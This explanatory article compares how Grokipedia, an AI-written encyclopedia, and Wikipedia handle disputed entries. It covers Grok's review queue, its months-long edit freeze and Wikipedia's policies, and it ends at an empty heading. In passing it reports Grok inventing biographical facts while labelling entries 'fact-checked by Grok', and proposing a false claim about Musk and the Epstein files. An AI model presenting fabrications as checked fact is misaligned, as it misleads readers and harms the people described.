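# Disputing and Correcting Entries in Machine-Written Reference Works

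## Machine-written reference works and their errors

A machine-written reference work is an encyclopedia or knowledge base whose entries a language model drafts and revises. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, which enables it to summarise documents, answer questions and compose articles. The largest such work is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI opened to the public in October 2025. xAI's model, Grok, writes most of the articles and decides most of the changes that readers suggest.

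Encyclopedias used automation before language models. On the English Wikipedia, small programs known as bots made 2–4% of edits in 2006 and about 16% by 2009 (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, *Epistemic Substitution*, 2026). Most of these bots reverted vandalism, enforced formatting or maintained links, under rules that human editors had written. Some added content, within narrow limits. A language model, by contrast, composes the claims and picks the sources to cite.

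### How an entry comes about

The operator, the company or body that runs the reference work and controls the model, gives the model web pages, documents and sometimes another encyclopedia as sources. The model writes a text from these sources and attaches citations. The operator stores the text as an entry at a fixed address, where every visitor sees the same version. The model later rewrites some or all of the entry, which is called regeneration, and can do this many times.

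An entry in a machine-written reference work is stored, while a chatbot's answer reaches one person and may come out differently for the next. Koch and Posztos (2026) point out in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* that an encyclopedia article is public and conveys legitimacy. A mistake in one therefore spreads further than a mistake in a chatbot's answer. Because the entry is stored, anyone who asks for a change can also point to a specific sentence, at least until the entry is regenerated.

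### Grokipedia and its comparison with Wikipedia

Musk presented Grokipedia as a remedy for what he regards as Wikipedia's left-wing bias. It launched on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 entries, according to *What did Elon change?* by Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), who downloaded nearly all of them within days. That was about 12% of the number in the English Wikipedia, but xAI had chosen popular subjects, and the matching Wikipedia pages drew roughly 69% of that site's page views in the same month. About 56% of the entries carried a notice that the text came from Wikipedia. Musk said the copying was deliberate, since the team had told Grok to start from Wikipedia's top million articles and change them. By mid-January 2026 Grokipedia had more than six million entries, according to Lakmusz's *Elon Musk's latest move* (2026). *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically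 No One Noticed* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a later count of 5.9 million, taken from Grokipedia's sitemap.

Most research on Grokipedia compares it with Wikipedia. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 of Wikipedia's most-edited English articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. It found that 34% of the pairs were similar and the rest diverged. Grokipedia's entries were longer on average, at 7,662 words to Wikipedia's 6,280, but had fewer references, at about 20 per thousand words to Wikipedia's 35. Nearly all the extra length was in the divergent pairs, where Grokipedia's entries averaged 8,983 words and Wikipedia's 6,915. In the similar pairs, the averages differed by only about 60 words.

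Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found that Grok was more likely to rewrite Wikipedia pages that had many references and pages where editors had recently been undoing one another's changes. It more often copied very popular pages unaltered. Their measure of rewriting is rough, because they counted a page as unaltered if it carried the Wikipedia notice, and Triedman and Mantzarlis found verbatim copying in entries without the notice. If the pattern holds, Grok's own prose is most common in entries where people already disagree, and those entries are the most likely to attract complaints.

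Grokipedia still cited sources less often than Wikipedia a year after the launch. Mehdizadeh and colleagues collected 1,000 matched pairs of articles in September 2026, with nearly 600,000 citations in total, and found 21.8 citations per thousand words on Grokipedia and 34.0 on Wikipedia. The share of citations to academic works was 2.7 times as large on Wikipedia, while the share to user-generated material, such as social media posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as large on Grokipedia.

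Two of Triedman and Mantzarlis's results seem to conflict with those of Mehdizadeh and colleagues. Across almost the whole launch version, not just the heavily edited pages, Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, perhaps because its entries are much longer. Grokipedia's hundred most-cited domains also included more academic websites than Wikipedia's. However, Triedman and Mantzarlis classified websites, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work, so a scholarly book counted as scholarly even when Wikipedia linked to it through Google Books. Triedman and Mantzarlis also found that 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations went to sites that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally unreliable", compared with 2.9% of Wikipedia's.

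None of these figures is an error rate. Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) state in an earlier version of their work, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, that their similarity measures do not assess factual accuracy, and Mehdizadeh and colleagues say the same of their source categories. Finding out how often an entry is wrong requires someone who knows the subject to read it line by line.

### Adair's check of two entries

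Bill Adair, a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and teaches at Duke University, checked the two Grokipedia entries under that name and published the results in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026). Adair found 32 errors in the 5,600-word entry "Bill Adair (journalist)", or one in every 175 words. Seven were hallucinations, statements that the model had apparently invented without a source. One was an award from Manhattan College that Adair never won, and another was a claim that PolitiFact started out by fact-checking a race for mayor of Tampa. Wikipedia's article on Adair is 700 words long, and Adair found no errors in it.

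The other entry merges two people named Bill Adair. According to the entry, he spent 19 years in minor league baseball, briefly managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970, then went to university in Arizona, founded PolitiFact and won a Pulitzer Prize. The baseball career belongs to Marion Danne "Bill" Adair, who died in 2002. The PolitiFact founder gave up counting the mistakes in this entry. Both entries were labeled "fact-checked by Grok".

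This count comes from one reader and one name, so it should not be extrapolated to six million entries. It is useful because the reader is a subject, the person or organisation that an entry describes, and a subject can immediately recognise an invented award that a stranger would need a long search to disprove. Fewer than a quarter of the errors were fabrications, the kind most people associate with language models.

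### Where an error can sit

An error can be in a source, the model's weights, the stored entry, or copies of the entry elsewhere, and each location requires a different correction.

Machine-written entries can repeat errors from their sources. Grokipedia's entry on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India contained the phrase "Commissioned on 1996", and Triedman and Mantzarlis found the same error in Wikipedia's article. An operator can correct the entry quickly, but the error may return if the model uses the same article when it next regenerates the entry. A lasting fix requires correcting the source, which the operator usually does not own.

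A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. If an entry lists an award that no source page mentions, the claim probably came from the weights. Nobody can find the false sentence there and delete it, because the weights do not contain it as a sentence. The operator has to either retrain the model or leave the weights unchanged and add a check, such as a rule that every claim needs a source or a list of past corrections that the model receives before it writes.

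The baseball entry's sources on each Bill Adair may be sound. If so, the model introduced the error when it combined them, and an ordinary edit to the stored text can remove it. This is the simplest repair, and it lasts as long as that text is kept.

Correcting an entry on the operator's site does not correct copies of it elsewhere. AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to figures that Koch and Posztos quote, and Mohammadi and Yasseri warn that its text may be used to train later models. Triedman and Mantzarlis have released their download of 883,858 entries for other researchers to use, and it still contains the errors those entries had in October 2025. An operator can do little about such copies except publish its corrections in a form that anyone reusing the text can find and apply.

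A complainant sees only the page and usually cannot tell which of these places the error came from, so the operator has to trace it.

### What it takes to show an error

The evidence a complainant needs depends on the kind of error. One good document is normally enough to correct a wrong date or job title. An outdated fact takes a little more evidence, because the text was true when the model wrote it and its old citations still support it. The complainant has to bring a newer source and show when things changed. For example, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, first sold shares to the public on 12 June 2026. Masnick quotes an account in which two researchers, Renée DiResta and Ronald Robertson, checked Grokipedia's entry on the company that summer and found that it still didn't mention the sale.

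When an entry merges two people, every sentence may be true of one of them and cite a reputable source. There may be no document showing that any sentence is false, so the complainant has to prove that the sources describe two different people. A death in 2002 makes this simple for the Adairs, but it could be laborious for two living people with the same name and profession.

Some citations do not support the claims they are attached to. PolitiFact (2025) found that Grokipedia's entry on the Canadian singer Feist cited a 2017 article for the claim that her father had died in May 2021. Anyone can see the problem by opening the source, but even experts often don't open it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), researchers asked scholars to assess a model's answers to academic questions, and the scholars rarely noticed false citation details. One did by chance,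 after seeing a mistake in their own name. Others found them when they had a checklist of possible errors.

Fabrications are harder to disprove, because few documents exist about things that never happened. No newspaper, for example, has reported that Manhattan College did not give Bill Adair an award. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which deals with errors in chatbots' medical answers, instructs checkers to distinguish statements that the evidence shows to be incorrect from those where the lack of evidence points to a fabrication. A correction channel, the whole route from a complaint to a repaired entry, needs the same distinction, because one that accepts only a contradicting source will turn away the people with the strongest grievance.

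Slant is the hardest fault to show, because every fact in a slanted entry may be right. Koch and Posztos compared politicians' biographies on Grokipedia and Wikipedia, using a program that estimates from each sentence whether its author supports conservatives or liberals. In their February 2026 sample of 572 Republicans and 590 Democrats, Grokipedia's version leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of the Republicans and 53% of the Democrats. They also used the voting records of 1,022 current and former members of Congress, and found that the author's apparent leaning changed about twice as much with the politician's own ideology on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. They concluded that Grokipedia exaggerates in both directions. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports a somewhat different problem. Language models rated how politicians come across, and Grokipedia portrayed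 the right-wing ones more favourably than Wikipedia did.

The pattern was visible only in a large sample. Wikipedia reports that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion law, while Grokipedia first calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". That description may well be accurate, and Koch and Posztos concede that their program cannot distinguish taking a side from describing one. A subject who objects to such a phrase has no document to cite and can only argue that the emphasis is wrong.

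### Contestability

A work or decision is contestable if people can challenge it, get reasons and have it changed if they are right. The idea of contestability comes from research on automated decisions about people, such as those on loans, hiring and prison sentences. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The submitters disagreed on whether contestability is a good in itself or a means to fairness and accountability, but broadly saw it as protection for individuals against a more powerful decision maker. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argues for "contestability by design", which means building ways to challenge a system into it from the start instead of adding an appeal at the end. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes Almada's minimum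 requirement, that users and third parties can effectively seek human intervention.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for a legal right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the principle that an authority must treat people fairly when it decides against them. They classify ways of contesting along two axes, one from precise rules to open-ended standards and the other from procedural guarantees to substantive rights. For an encyclopedia, a promise to answer every complaint within thirty days would be a procedural rule, while a promise to remove whatever is false would create a substantive right.

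Contestability needs some adjusting before it fits an encyclopedia. The Australian submissions called for it in decisions that significantly affect a person. An entry on a power station doesn't affect anyone that way, yet a reader who spots a mistake in it has a good reason to want it fixed. Almada's mention of third parties suits this case better. A reader could also contest either the entry itself or the operator's refusal to change it.

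The accuracy of a reference work is separate from whether people can dispute its errors. A better model might halve the errors and still leave the people described in the remaining wrong entries no way to challenge them. Wikipedia also has errors and biases, but its openness makes bias "visible and contestable", as Mohammadi and Yasseri put it.

A reference work is contestable only if someone must decide each complaint, explain the decision and change the text when the complaint is valid. A feedback button falls short because it sends the operator a message without obliging them to act on it. Lyons and colleagues cite Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, in which people who had appealed against a platform's decision complained that they never got a reply.

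### The stages of a dispute

Lyons and colleagues draw a sequence of steps from the submissions. A person learns that a decision exists and that they can challenge it, receives an explanation, finds a way to request a review, and gets a new outcome, which they may contest in turn until they have no further way to appeal. For a stored text, the sequence must also include correcting the page, since a successful challenge does not by itself change the text.

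A dispute over an entry therefore has six stages: complaint, evidence, decision, appeal, repair and record. Suppose that Adair objects to the baseball entry. In his complaint, he identifies the passages and explains that they describe another man. His evidence might be an obituary from 2002 and a current staff page at Duke. A person or a model then decides and gives reasons. If the complaint is rejected, Adair can appeal to a different judge. Repair means separating the two lives in the stored text and addressing whatever led the model to join them. The record is a public log of proposed changes, decisions and reasons, so that the next person who finds a baseball career in a journalist's biography can see that the question has come up before.

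## How Grokipedia handles suggested corrections

Readers can suggest corrections to Grokipedia but cannot edit it themselves. Grok decides whether to accept each suggestion. For about six months after the launch, these decisions often took only minutes. They stopped in April 2026, without any announcement from xAI, and did not resume until late September.

### From suggestion to changed text

To suggest a correction, a reader must log in, highlight the passage and fill in a form with the proposed change and its sources. The suggestion enters a public queue with the status "in review". Grok then marks it "approved" or "rejected" and gives reasons. An approved suggestion becomes "implemented" once the text has changed, so a correction can be approved before it appears in the entry.

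Every entry has an "Edits History" tab that lists the suggestions for it. *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2* (Hart, 2025) describes this log, which gives the time and content of each suggestion, along with Grok's decision and reasoning. Readers cannot sort the log, and it does not show where in the entry the text changed, so they have to search for approved changes, sometimes through thousands of words. Adair notes that Wikipedia is more transparent because it reveals details about its editors and every change they make.

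Grokipedia has no separate appeals process. A reader can reword a rejected suggestion and resubmit it, but Grok decides again. Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, has tried to correct her Grokipedia entry. She writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that a person can bring counter-evidence to human editors on a Wikipedia discussion page and appeal, whereas on Grokipedia "it's not really clear that it's listening."

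In roughly the first month, 4,506 people proposed 13,116 edits to 4,730 Grokipedia pages, according to Hadad and colleagues. They compared 845 of these pages with the same pages on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors focused on people in the news, such as Dick Cheney, who had just died, and Zohran Mamdani. Grokipedia's contributors paid those pages little attention and focused on Musk and his companies, Adolf Hitler, Vladimir Putin, COVID-19 and climate change. Many of the early suggestions therefore concerned subjects on which people disagree about emphasis as well as facts, and a reviewer cannot settle such disagreements just by checking facts.

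### Corrections within minutes

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University collected Grokipedia's edits from October 2025 to January 2026. The median suggestion in its data received a decision in about three minutes (cited in DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*), a speed few encyclopedias with human editors could match.

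*Musk Launches Grokipedia, an AI-written Encyclopedia*, an article in The Cornell Review, describes a test of the system on Cornell University's entry. The Review, a publication by Cornell students and alumni, had found at least ten errors in the entry. It submitted two corrections and one suggestion, and Grok updated the page within seven minutes. Grok changed the opening year of the Johnson Art Museum from 1980 to 1973 and replaced the endowment's 8.7% return for fiscal year 2024 with the newer figure of 12.3%. It also added a paragraph about the university's program in Washington, as the Review had suggested.

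These were easy requests. The Washington paragraph is a little different, because the Review pointed out a gap and Grok wrote the text to fill it. Approving a suggestion can thus add sentences that no reader has proposed or checked, and these can contain new errors.

Nuseir Yassin, who makes videos as Nas Daily, estimated that Grokipedia's 10,000-word entry on him was about 95% accurate, but it mentioned a divorce, and he had never been married. IBTimes UK's *Can Elon Musk's Grokipedia Beat Wikipedia?* describes the correction, based on a post Yassin published on 11 January 2026. He marked the sentence and typed a short note saying that he had never married. Grok scanned hours of his content, approved the change and published it almost immediately.

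If Yassin's account is right, Grok looked for the evidence itself and did not require a document proving that a marriage had never taken place. That is an advantage in a dispute over a fabrication. But Yassin has put much of his life on video, and a reviewer would have far less material to search if the subject were a private person. A system that accepts a subject's word also needs a way to verify the subject's identity, and IBTimes UK mentions no check that Yassin was the person typing the note.

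DiResta waited about two weeks for Grokipedia to correct two errors in her entry. The entry said that her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online misinformation, had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. This claim was false, but it had appeared in written testimony to Congress. The entry also connected the team with Twitter's handling of a story about Hunter Biden's laptop, which even the testimony did not do. Hadad and colleagues' data contain hardly any edits between 4 and 13 November 2025, so DiResta's request may have fallen into an early pause in editing. Grok may also take longer to correct a false claim that has a citation.

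These cases don't show how often Grok accepts suggested corrections. A quick correction makes a good story, and Yassin's post drew millions of views, so people have more reason to post about one than about a rejected suggestion.

### Grok's suggestions to itself

The Columbia Journalism Review published the Tow Center's analysis of Grokipedia's suggested corrections, *Grok Is Now Editing Itself*, in February 2026. It found that suggestions from Grok had risen sharply in December and now made up more than three-quarters of the total. Many of these seemed to come from trending topics or the day's news on X, Musk's social network. Grok accepted 70% of the suggestions that people made and about two-thirds of its own.

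DiResta and Robertson later found a lower share for the model, with two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor", submitting 57.8% of the suggestions in their sample. The two results are compatible, since their sample also covers the first weeks, when people still made most of the suggestions, and favours popular pages.

Grok rejects about a third of its own suggestions, sometimes for reasons a human editor might give. After Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, refused an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters, Grok proposed adding the refusal to her entry. It then rejected the proposal as "minor interpersonal conflict over empirical substance". Grok's review of its own suggestions seems to filter out trivia, at least.

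Whether it also filters out falsehoods is less clear. On 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that he had never been mentioned in the Epstein files, the government's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A batch the government had released the day before mentioned Musk several times. CJR does not report whether Grok approved the addition. The example shows why it's risky to have the same model suggest and review edits. If the model lacks a piece of information when it makes a suggestion, it may well lack it when it judges the suggestion, and so miss the error.

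Grokipedia's acceptance rates depend more on which corrections people suggest than on how well Grok judges them. A reviewer who approved every true correction and no false ones could have a rate of 70% or 95%, depending on what share of the suggestions were true. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, people review the edits that other users suggest. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) examined 3.9 million of these edits and found that reviewers had accepted 84%. The rejected edits tended to make larger changes and to come from less experienced users, who had made 34 earlier edits on average, compared with 58 for users whose edits were accepted.

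The small gap between 70% and two-thirds is mildly reassuring, because a model that simply favoured its own work would have produced a gap in the other direction. But the comparison assumes that the two groups of suggestions were equally good. To find out how often Grok decides correctly, someone would have to check the facts behind a sample of its decisions.

### The rewrite of 14 March

In the summer of 2026, DiResta and Robertson, a Stanford researcher, compared the edits in the Tow Center's archive with the corresponding pages on the live site. Many suggestions that Grok had accepted now appeared as "rejected".

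Some suggestions that Grokipedia had approved now appear as rejected, probably because of a rewrite of the whole encyclopedia on 14 March. Grokipedia ties each suggestion to the words the reader highlighted. When the rewrite changed those words, the system could no longer find them, and it reclassified the old suggestion as rejected, with the error message "Highlighted section not found". The entry on the actress Prunella Scales had ten suggestions from the launch week, all marked as approved in the archive. Nine now appear as rejected, although the new text seems to include the suggested changes.

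So a reader may find the correction in the entry but a rejection in the log. The problem is worse for auditors, because a count of approvals taken after 14 March will be too low and can't be corrected without a copy of the earlier log. The Tow Center had a copy because it had been saving Grokipedia's public feed of edits. That feed worked on 12 January but returned an error page by 5 March, so an outside researcher who started later could not have built the same archive.

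This failure has more to do with machine writing than with machine judgment. A person reviewing the suggestions would have lost the same anchors, because a log that points to passages of text is reliable only while those passages stay unchanged. But human editors rarely reword a whole encyclopedia in a day. xAI could have avoided the problem by storing each decision with a copy of the text at the time. It could also have given suggestions with lost anchors a separate status, since a technical fault in the log doesn't justify marking a decision as reversed.

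### The freeze

DiResta and Robertson began their study after one of them noticed suggestions that had been "in review" for more than six weeks. They first suspected that Grok was avoiding sensitive topics. To test this, they suggested adding SpaceX's share sale, a plain fact with ample sources. Other readers had already suggested the same update, some the day after the sale, and were still waiting.

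DiResta and Robertson then checked how far the problem extended. Grokipedia has no list of its most popular entries, but its search box suggests the most-viewed pages whose titles contain a given word. They entered the 10,000 most common title words and obtained over 300,000 pages. Of the pages they examined, 34,519 had at least one suggested correction, for a total of 225,496. None of these pages had an approval or rejection from the previous three months. On the entry for ChatGPT, Grok had approved twelve suggestions on 24 April, the day they arrived, and had decided nothing since.

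A sample built this way leans towards popular pages, so its percentages may not hold for Grokipedia as a whole. This matters little for the main finding, because the most-read pages would be a likely place for Grok to still be making decisions if it was making them anywhere, and the stalled entries ranged from the largest political ones to one on a second-division football club.

DiResta and Robertson also considered whether junk had overwhelmed the system. They found that 97% of the suggestions carried the tag "UPDATE_INFORMATION", which they treat as a sign of a factual correction, and that Grok had approved or implemented 76.5% of these before the freeze. The tag is weak evidence, because a false claim can also be submitted as an update, and the Tow Center's logs included spam, vandalism and attempts to slant entries. The approval rate is better evidence that junk had not overwhelmed the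 system, because it shows that Grok was still deciding suggestions and accepting most of them. The true rate may have been higher, because the March rewrite had turned some approvals into rejections.

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages, had copies of about 480 entries from both before and after 24 April. The body text was the same in every pair, so these copies showed no sign that Grok was still changing entries out of sight after the queue stopped.

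The shutdown seems to have happened in stages. Grok's two accounts stopped making suggestions between March and the middle of April. Approved suggestions from readers apparently stopped reaching the text around 22 March, although readers could still receive approvals for about another month, until the decisions ended.

By early August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. People had submitted an average of 216 a week since April, or a little more than 3,000 over about fifteen weeks. If the two figures cover the same pages, nearly 10,000 of the waiting suggestions must date from before the freeze, about 4% of everything submitted by then. DiResta and Robertson do not break the backlog down by date or author, so these could be reader requests, Grok's own proposals or both. A median of three minutes does not rule out such a backlog, because the median would be the same even if the slowest suggestions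 waited forever.

xAI did not explain the halt. The site went on accepting suggestions, and readers on Reddit and X traded guesses about whether the project was dead. One frequent contributor wrote in mid-June that the queue had been stuck for more than 50 days, and that someone he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged the complaint but could not say when it would be fixed. Grokipedia had 6.7 million visits that month, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb. A person with a false statement in their entry had no way to get it removed through the site, and nothing on the form told them so.

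xAI is at fault for keeping the suggestion form open during the freeze, when nothing was processing submissions. The freeze is not evidence against machine review, since suggestions would also pile up if a company quietly closed a complaints desk staffed by people. But the design did create a single point of failure. Only Grok could accept or reject suggestions and change entries, so one interruption stopped every correction on the site, and volunteers could not fix even obvious errors.

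### Since the restart

Grokipedia began accepting edits again in late September 2026, around the release of version 0.3. Alexios Mantzarlis, who had co-written the study of the launch version with Triedman, then checked its pages on ten countries whose leadership had changed since Grokipedia stopped accepting edits. Eight named the wrong head of government. The results appeared on 2 October in Silverman's *Briefing* (2026), a newsletter from Indicator.

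Grokipedia still listed Keir Starmer as prime minister of the United Kingdom, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Wikipedia had made that change the same day. Grokipedia's page on Benin named Patrice Talon as president five months after Romuald Wadagni had replaced him. Its pages on Colombia, Costa Rica, Iraq and Morocco did not mention those countries' new leaders.

Mantzarlis chose countries where an update was due, so the eight-in-ten figure doesn't measure Grokipedia's overall error rate. The check also came only days after the restart, when Grok may still have been catching up. It does show that xAI reopened the site without first bringing it up to date. xAI knew exactly when the entries had stopped changing, which readers did not, and could easily have compiled a short list of the national leaders who had taken office since April.

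Some pages included the new fact in only one place. The entry on SpaceX mentioned the June share sale in its third paragraph but described it as a future event further down. The entry on the Indian Premier League, a cricket competition, reported that Royal Challengers Bengaluru had won the 2026 title, but another section described the tournament as "scheduled to begin on March 28, 2026." The entry on Hungary included Péter Magyar's election victory but referred to his time as prime minister only in the future tense.

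A procedure that starts from one highlighted passage is likely to leave contradictions like these unless the reviewer also searches the rest of the entry for the same fact. The length of Grokipedia's entries makes this worse. Adair found in November that his entry explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times and gave his academic title four times. If such a detail were wrong, he might have to get Grok to correct it each time it appears.

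## How Wikipedia settles disputes

Almost anyone can directly change a Wikipedia article or undo someone else's change, so editors argue about changes after they appear, and with one another instead of with an operator. Jimmy Wales, who founded Wikipedia with Larry Sanger in 2001, settled the major disputes himself until late 2003, according to a history in The Signpost (2012), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers. He then passed the job to a mediation committee and an arbitration committee. Editors added the informal procedures now used for most arguments over article text.

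### From an edit to a closing statement

Suppose an article on a dam blames its collapse on poor maintenance, and an editor who has read the official inquiry thinks a flood caused it. She changes the sentence, cites the inquiry and explains herself in an edit summary, a short note stored with each version. Another editor prefers the old sentence and restores it, which Wikipedians call reverting. Each change appears immediately, and the page's history keeps every version. To stop editors from repeatedly undoing each other's changes, Wikipedia limits each editor to three reverts on a page within 24 hours.

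Two editors who disagree about an article's text have to discuss it on the article's talk page, which every article has. Nearly all the later steps in Wikipedia's dispute resolution policy require this discussion first, and arguing through edit summaries does not count. In the meantime, either editor can tag the article or the disputed sentence to warn readers. These tags stay in the page's history, so *I Beg to Differ* (2021) could match them with the conversations going on at the time.

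If the dam editors can't agree on the talk page, they have several choices. Since there are only two of them, they can ask for a third opinion, an informal view from someone who has had no part in the argument. If they disagree about how a particular rule applies, they can go to a specialist noticeboard, a public page where people who know that rule give advice. For example, they could use the reliable sources noticeboard if one editor was relying on a campaign group's website. Other noticeboards deal with neutrality, fringe theories and original research.

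For a more complicated disagreement, volunteers at the dispute resolution noticeboard guide the discussion and look for a compromise. Wikipedia's guide to dispute resolution recommends the noticeboard to anyone who doesn't know where to go next. Editors can decline to take part, but the others can then reach a decision without them.

A request for comment reaches the most people. One editor writes a short question, such as whether the article should give the flood as the main cause, and a bot notifies volunteers who have signed up for such notices. After 30 days a bot takes down the notice, even if the question isn't settled. An experienced editor who took no part may close the discussion with a statement of what the participants agreed on. Participants sometimes vote, but the closer is supposed to look for a consensus in their arguments.

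A volunteer at Wikipedia's dispute resolution noticeboard closed a case about the article on antifa in the United States by finding "a very clear consensus" against the editor who had brought the complaint. The volunteer advised that editor to walk away and try again some day with better sources. Decisions about content are never quite final, because new evidence can reopen them.

*Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) examined discussions on Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, and found that some ended without consensus and so without action, while others lay inactive for long periods. Such deadlocks favour the existing content.

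### Rulings on behaviour

The people who can impose decisions on Wikipedia rule mainly on how editors behave. Administrators are volunteers who can block accounts, delete pages and protect pages from editing. An administrator could block one of the editors in the dam dispute for insults or endless reverting, but has no special say in what the article gives as the cause of the collapse. Volunteers close complaints about content at the administrators' noticeboards and send them elsewhere.

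The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers, is the last resort. According to Wikipedia's page on arbitration requests, it makes binding decisions, primarily in serious conduct disputes that other editors have failed to resolve, and hears appeals from people who have been blocked or banned. It does not take disputes over article content.

Wikipedia has no body that decides what is true. Editors compare published sources, so someone who knows a fact first-hand may lose to someone who can cite a newspaper, as the novelist Philip Roth found when he disputed an account of one of his own books. Ruling on editors' conduct rather than on content is sensible for a volunteer project, because it is much easier to judge whether someone has reverted four times in a day than why a dam failed. But it leaves other editors with few ways to stop someone who politely persists in an error.

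### The Seigenthaler hoax

These procedures start only when somebody notices an error. On 26 May 2005, an unregistered user created a short Wikipedia article about John Seigenthaler, a retired newspaper editor who had worked for Robert Kennedy in the early 1960s. The user falsely claimed that Seigenthaler had briefly been a suspect in the assassinations of both John and Robert Kennedy and had lived in the Soviet Union for 13 years. Three days later, a volunteer corrected the spelling of "early" but changed nothing else.

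The false text stayed up for 120 days, until a colleague of Seigenthaler's replaced it with an official biography on 23 September. Correcting the page took a single edit once someone who knew the facts had found it. The Signpost's *Retired journalist complains about false biography* (2005) found that very few other articles had linked to the page, which helps explain why nobody had corrected it earlier.

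Seigenthaler (2005), in *A false Wikipedia 'biography'*, writes that the false claims about him were public for 132 days, counting the time the old version remained in the page's public history, until early October. Wales did not know how to delete individual versions and had to ask in a chat room for someone who did. Answers.com and Reference.com, which copied Wikipedia automatically, showed the claims for another three weeks.

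Seigenthaler could not find out who had written the article because the writer's internet provider would not name its customer without a subpoena. Brian Chase, a manager at a delivery company in Nashville, came forward in December. He had meant the article as a joke on a co-worker and thought Wikipedia was a "gag" encyclopedia, according to Page in *Author apologizes for fake Wikipedia biography*.

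Shortly before, Wales had told an interviewer that Wikipedia's volunteers corrected mistakes within minutes. That may well have been true of obscenities and blanked pages, which anyone watching the latest changes can spot. Since 2010, a bot called ClueBot NG has also used machine learning to find vandalism. A false but grammatical sentence about an obscure person is much harder to catch, because a reader has to know the facts or look them up. The speed at which vandalism is reverted is therefore a poor guide to how long a plausible falsehood survives.

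### The rules for living people

That December, Wikipedia introduced a separate policy on biographies of living persons. It requires editors to remove contentious claims about a living person immediately, without waiting for discussion, if the claims have no source or a poor one, whether they are flattering or damaging. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to keep or restore the text, so that side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. After a removal in good faith, nobody may restore the same text without consensus.

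A deadlock therefore keeps a disputed sentence about a living person out of the article, whereas it would leave the disputed sentence about the dam in place. The hoax article cited no sources, so any reader could have emptied it under this policy on the day it appeared. The policy helps less when reputable newspapers have printed a false claim. Editors may then keep the allegation, but they should also report the subject's denial.

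Wikipedia discourages people from editing articles about themselves because they have a conflict of interest. Its living-persons policy does allow them to fix very obvious errors and delete badly sourced claims, and other editors should not treat this as vandalism, even if an unregistered user blanks the whole page. Adair overstates the conflict-of-interest rule by describing it as a prohibition. He has left his own article alone, although he thinks it highlights trivial events in his career and neglects larger ones.

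For anything less clear-cut, the subject makes an edit request by posting the proposed change and its sources on the talk page and declaring the conflict of interest, so that an editor without one can decide. Requests wait in a public queue until a volunteer takes them up, with no deadline for an answer. A subject who gets nowhere can ask uninvolved editors on Wikipedia's biographies of living persons noticeboard to look at the article. A bot archives discussions there after seven days, so a complaint can be removed from the noticeboard before anyone responds.

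People with legal or other serious concerns can also email Wikipedia's volunteer response team without having to argue their case in public. A separate oversight team can remove personal information or possible libel from a page's history as well as its current text, a job that Wales had to improvise in 2005. Anyone still dissatisfied can write to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia.

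Wikipedia's policy on living people covers more than a million articles. If a relatively unknown person asks for their article to be deleted and the editors cannot agree, an administrator may delete it. The policy does not normally protect companies.

### Requests that nobody closes

The best measurements of the process cover requests for comment. Jane Im, Amy Zhang and two colleagues compiled a dataset of 7,316 requests made on the English Wikipedia between 2011 and 2017 (Im 2018, *rfc.sql*). According to MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, an editor had formally closed about 57% of them, and about 33% had gone stale, meaning that the notice expired without a resolution. The other 10% or so ended informally because the participants overwhelmingly agreed.

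The researchers also interviewed ten of the editors who closed requests most often. Some requests failed because the opening question was unclear or deliberately slanted. Others failed because long bickering produced a thread nobody wanted to read, or because the subject was too obscure to interest outsiders. Zhang said that Wikipedia was short of people willing to close discussions, especially long and consequential ones. Those disputes may therefore be the least likely to be decided.

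A third is a high failure rate for the main formal procedure, but it doesn't represent all disputes. Editors settle many easier arguments earlier and normally make a request only after the talk page has failed. The requests also included proposals to change Wikipedia's own policies. Anyone can still edit an article after a request about it goes stale, whereas readers could only wait during Grokipedia's freeze.

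Im and her colleagues built a model that predicted, one week into a discussion, whether it would go stale, and it was right 75% of the time. Useful signals included the length of the discussion, the participants' experience and the hostility of their comments. An editor who received such a warning could invite more people before the thread became unreadable. According to WikiConference's *Supporting deliberation and resolution on Wikipedia* (2019), the team later tested Wikum, a tool that lets several people summarise a long discussion piece by piece, and eight editors who often close discussions found it promising. Neither tool helps much when no outsider is interested in the dispute.

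### What an outsider can check

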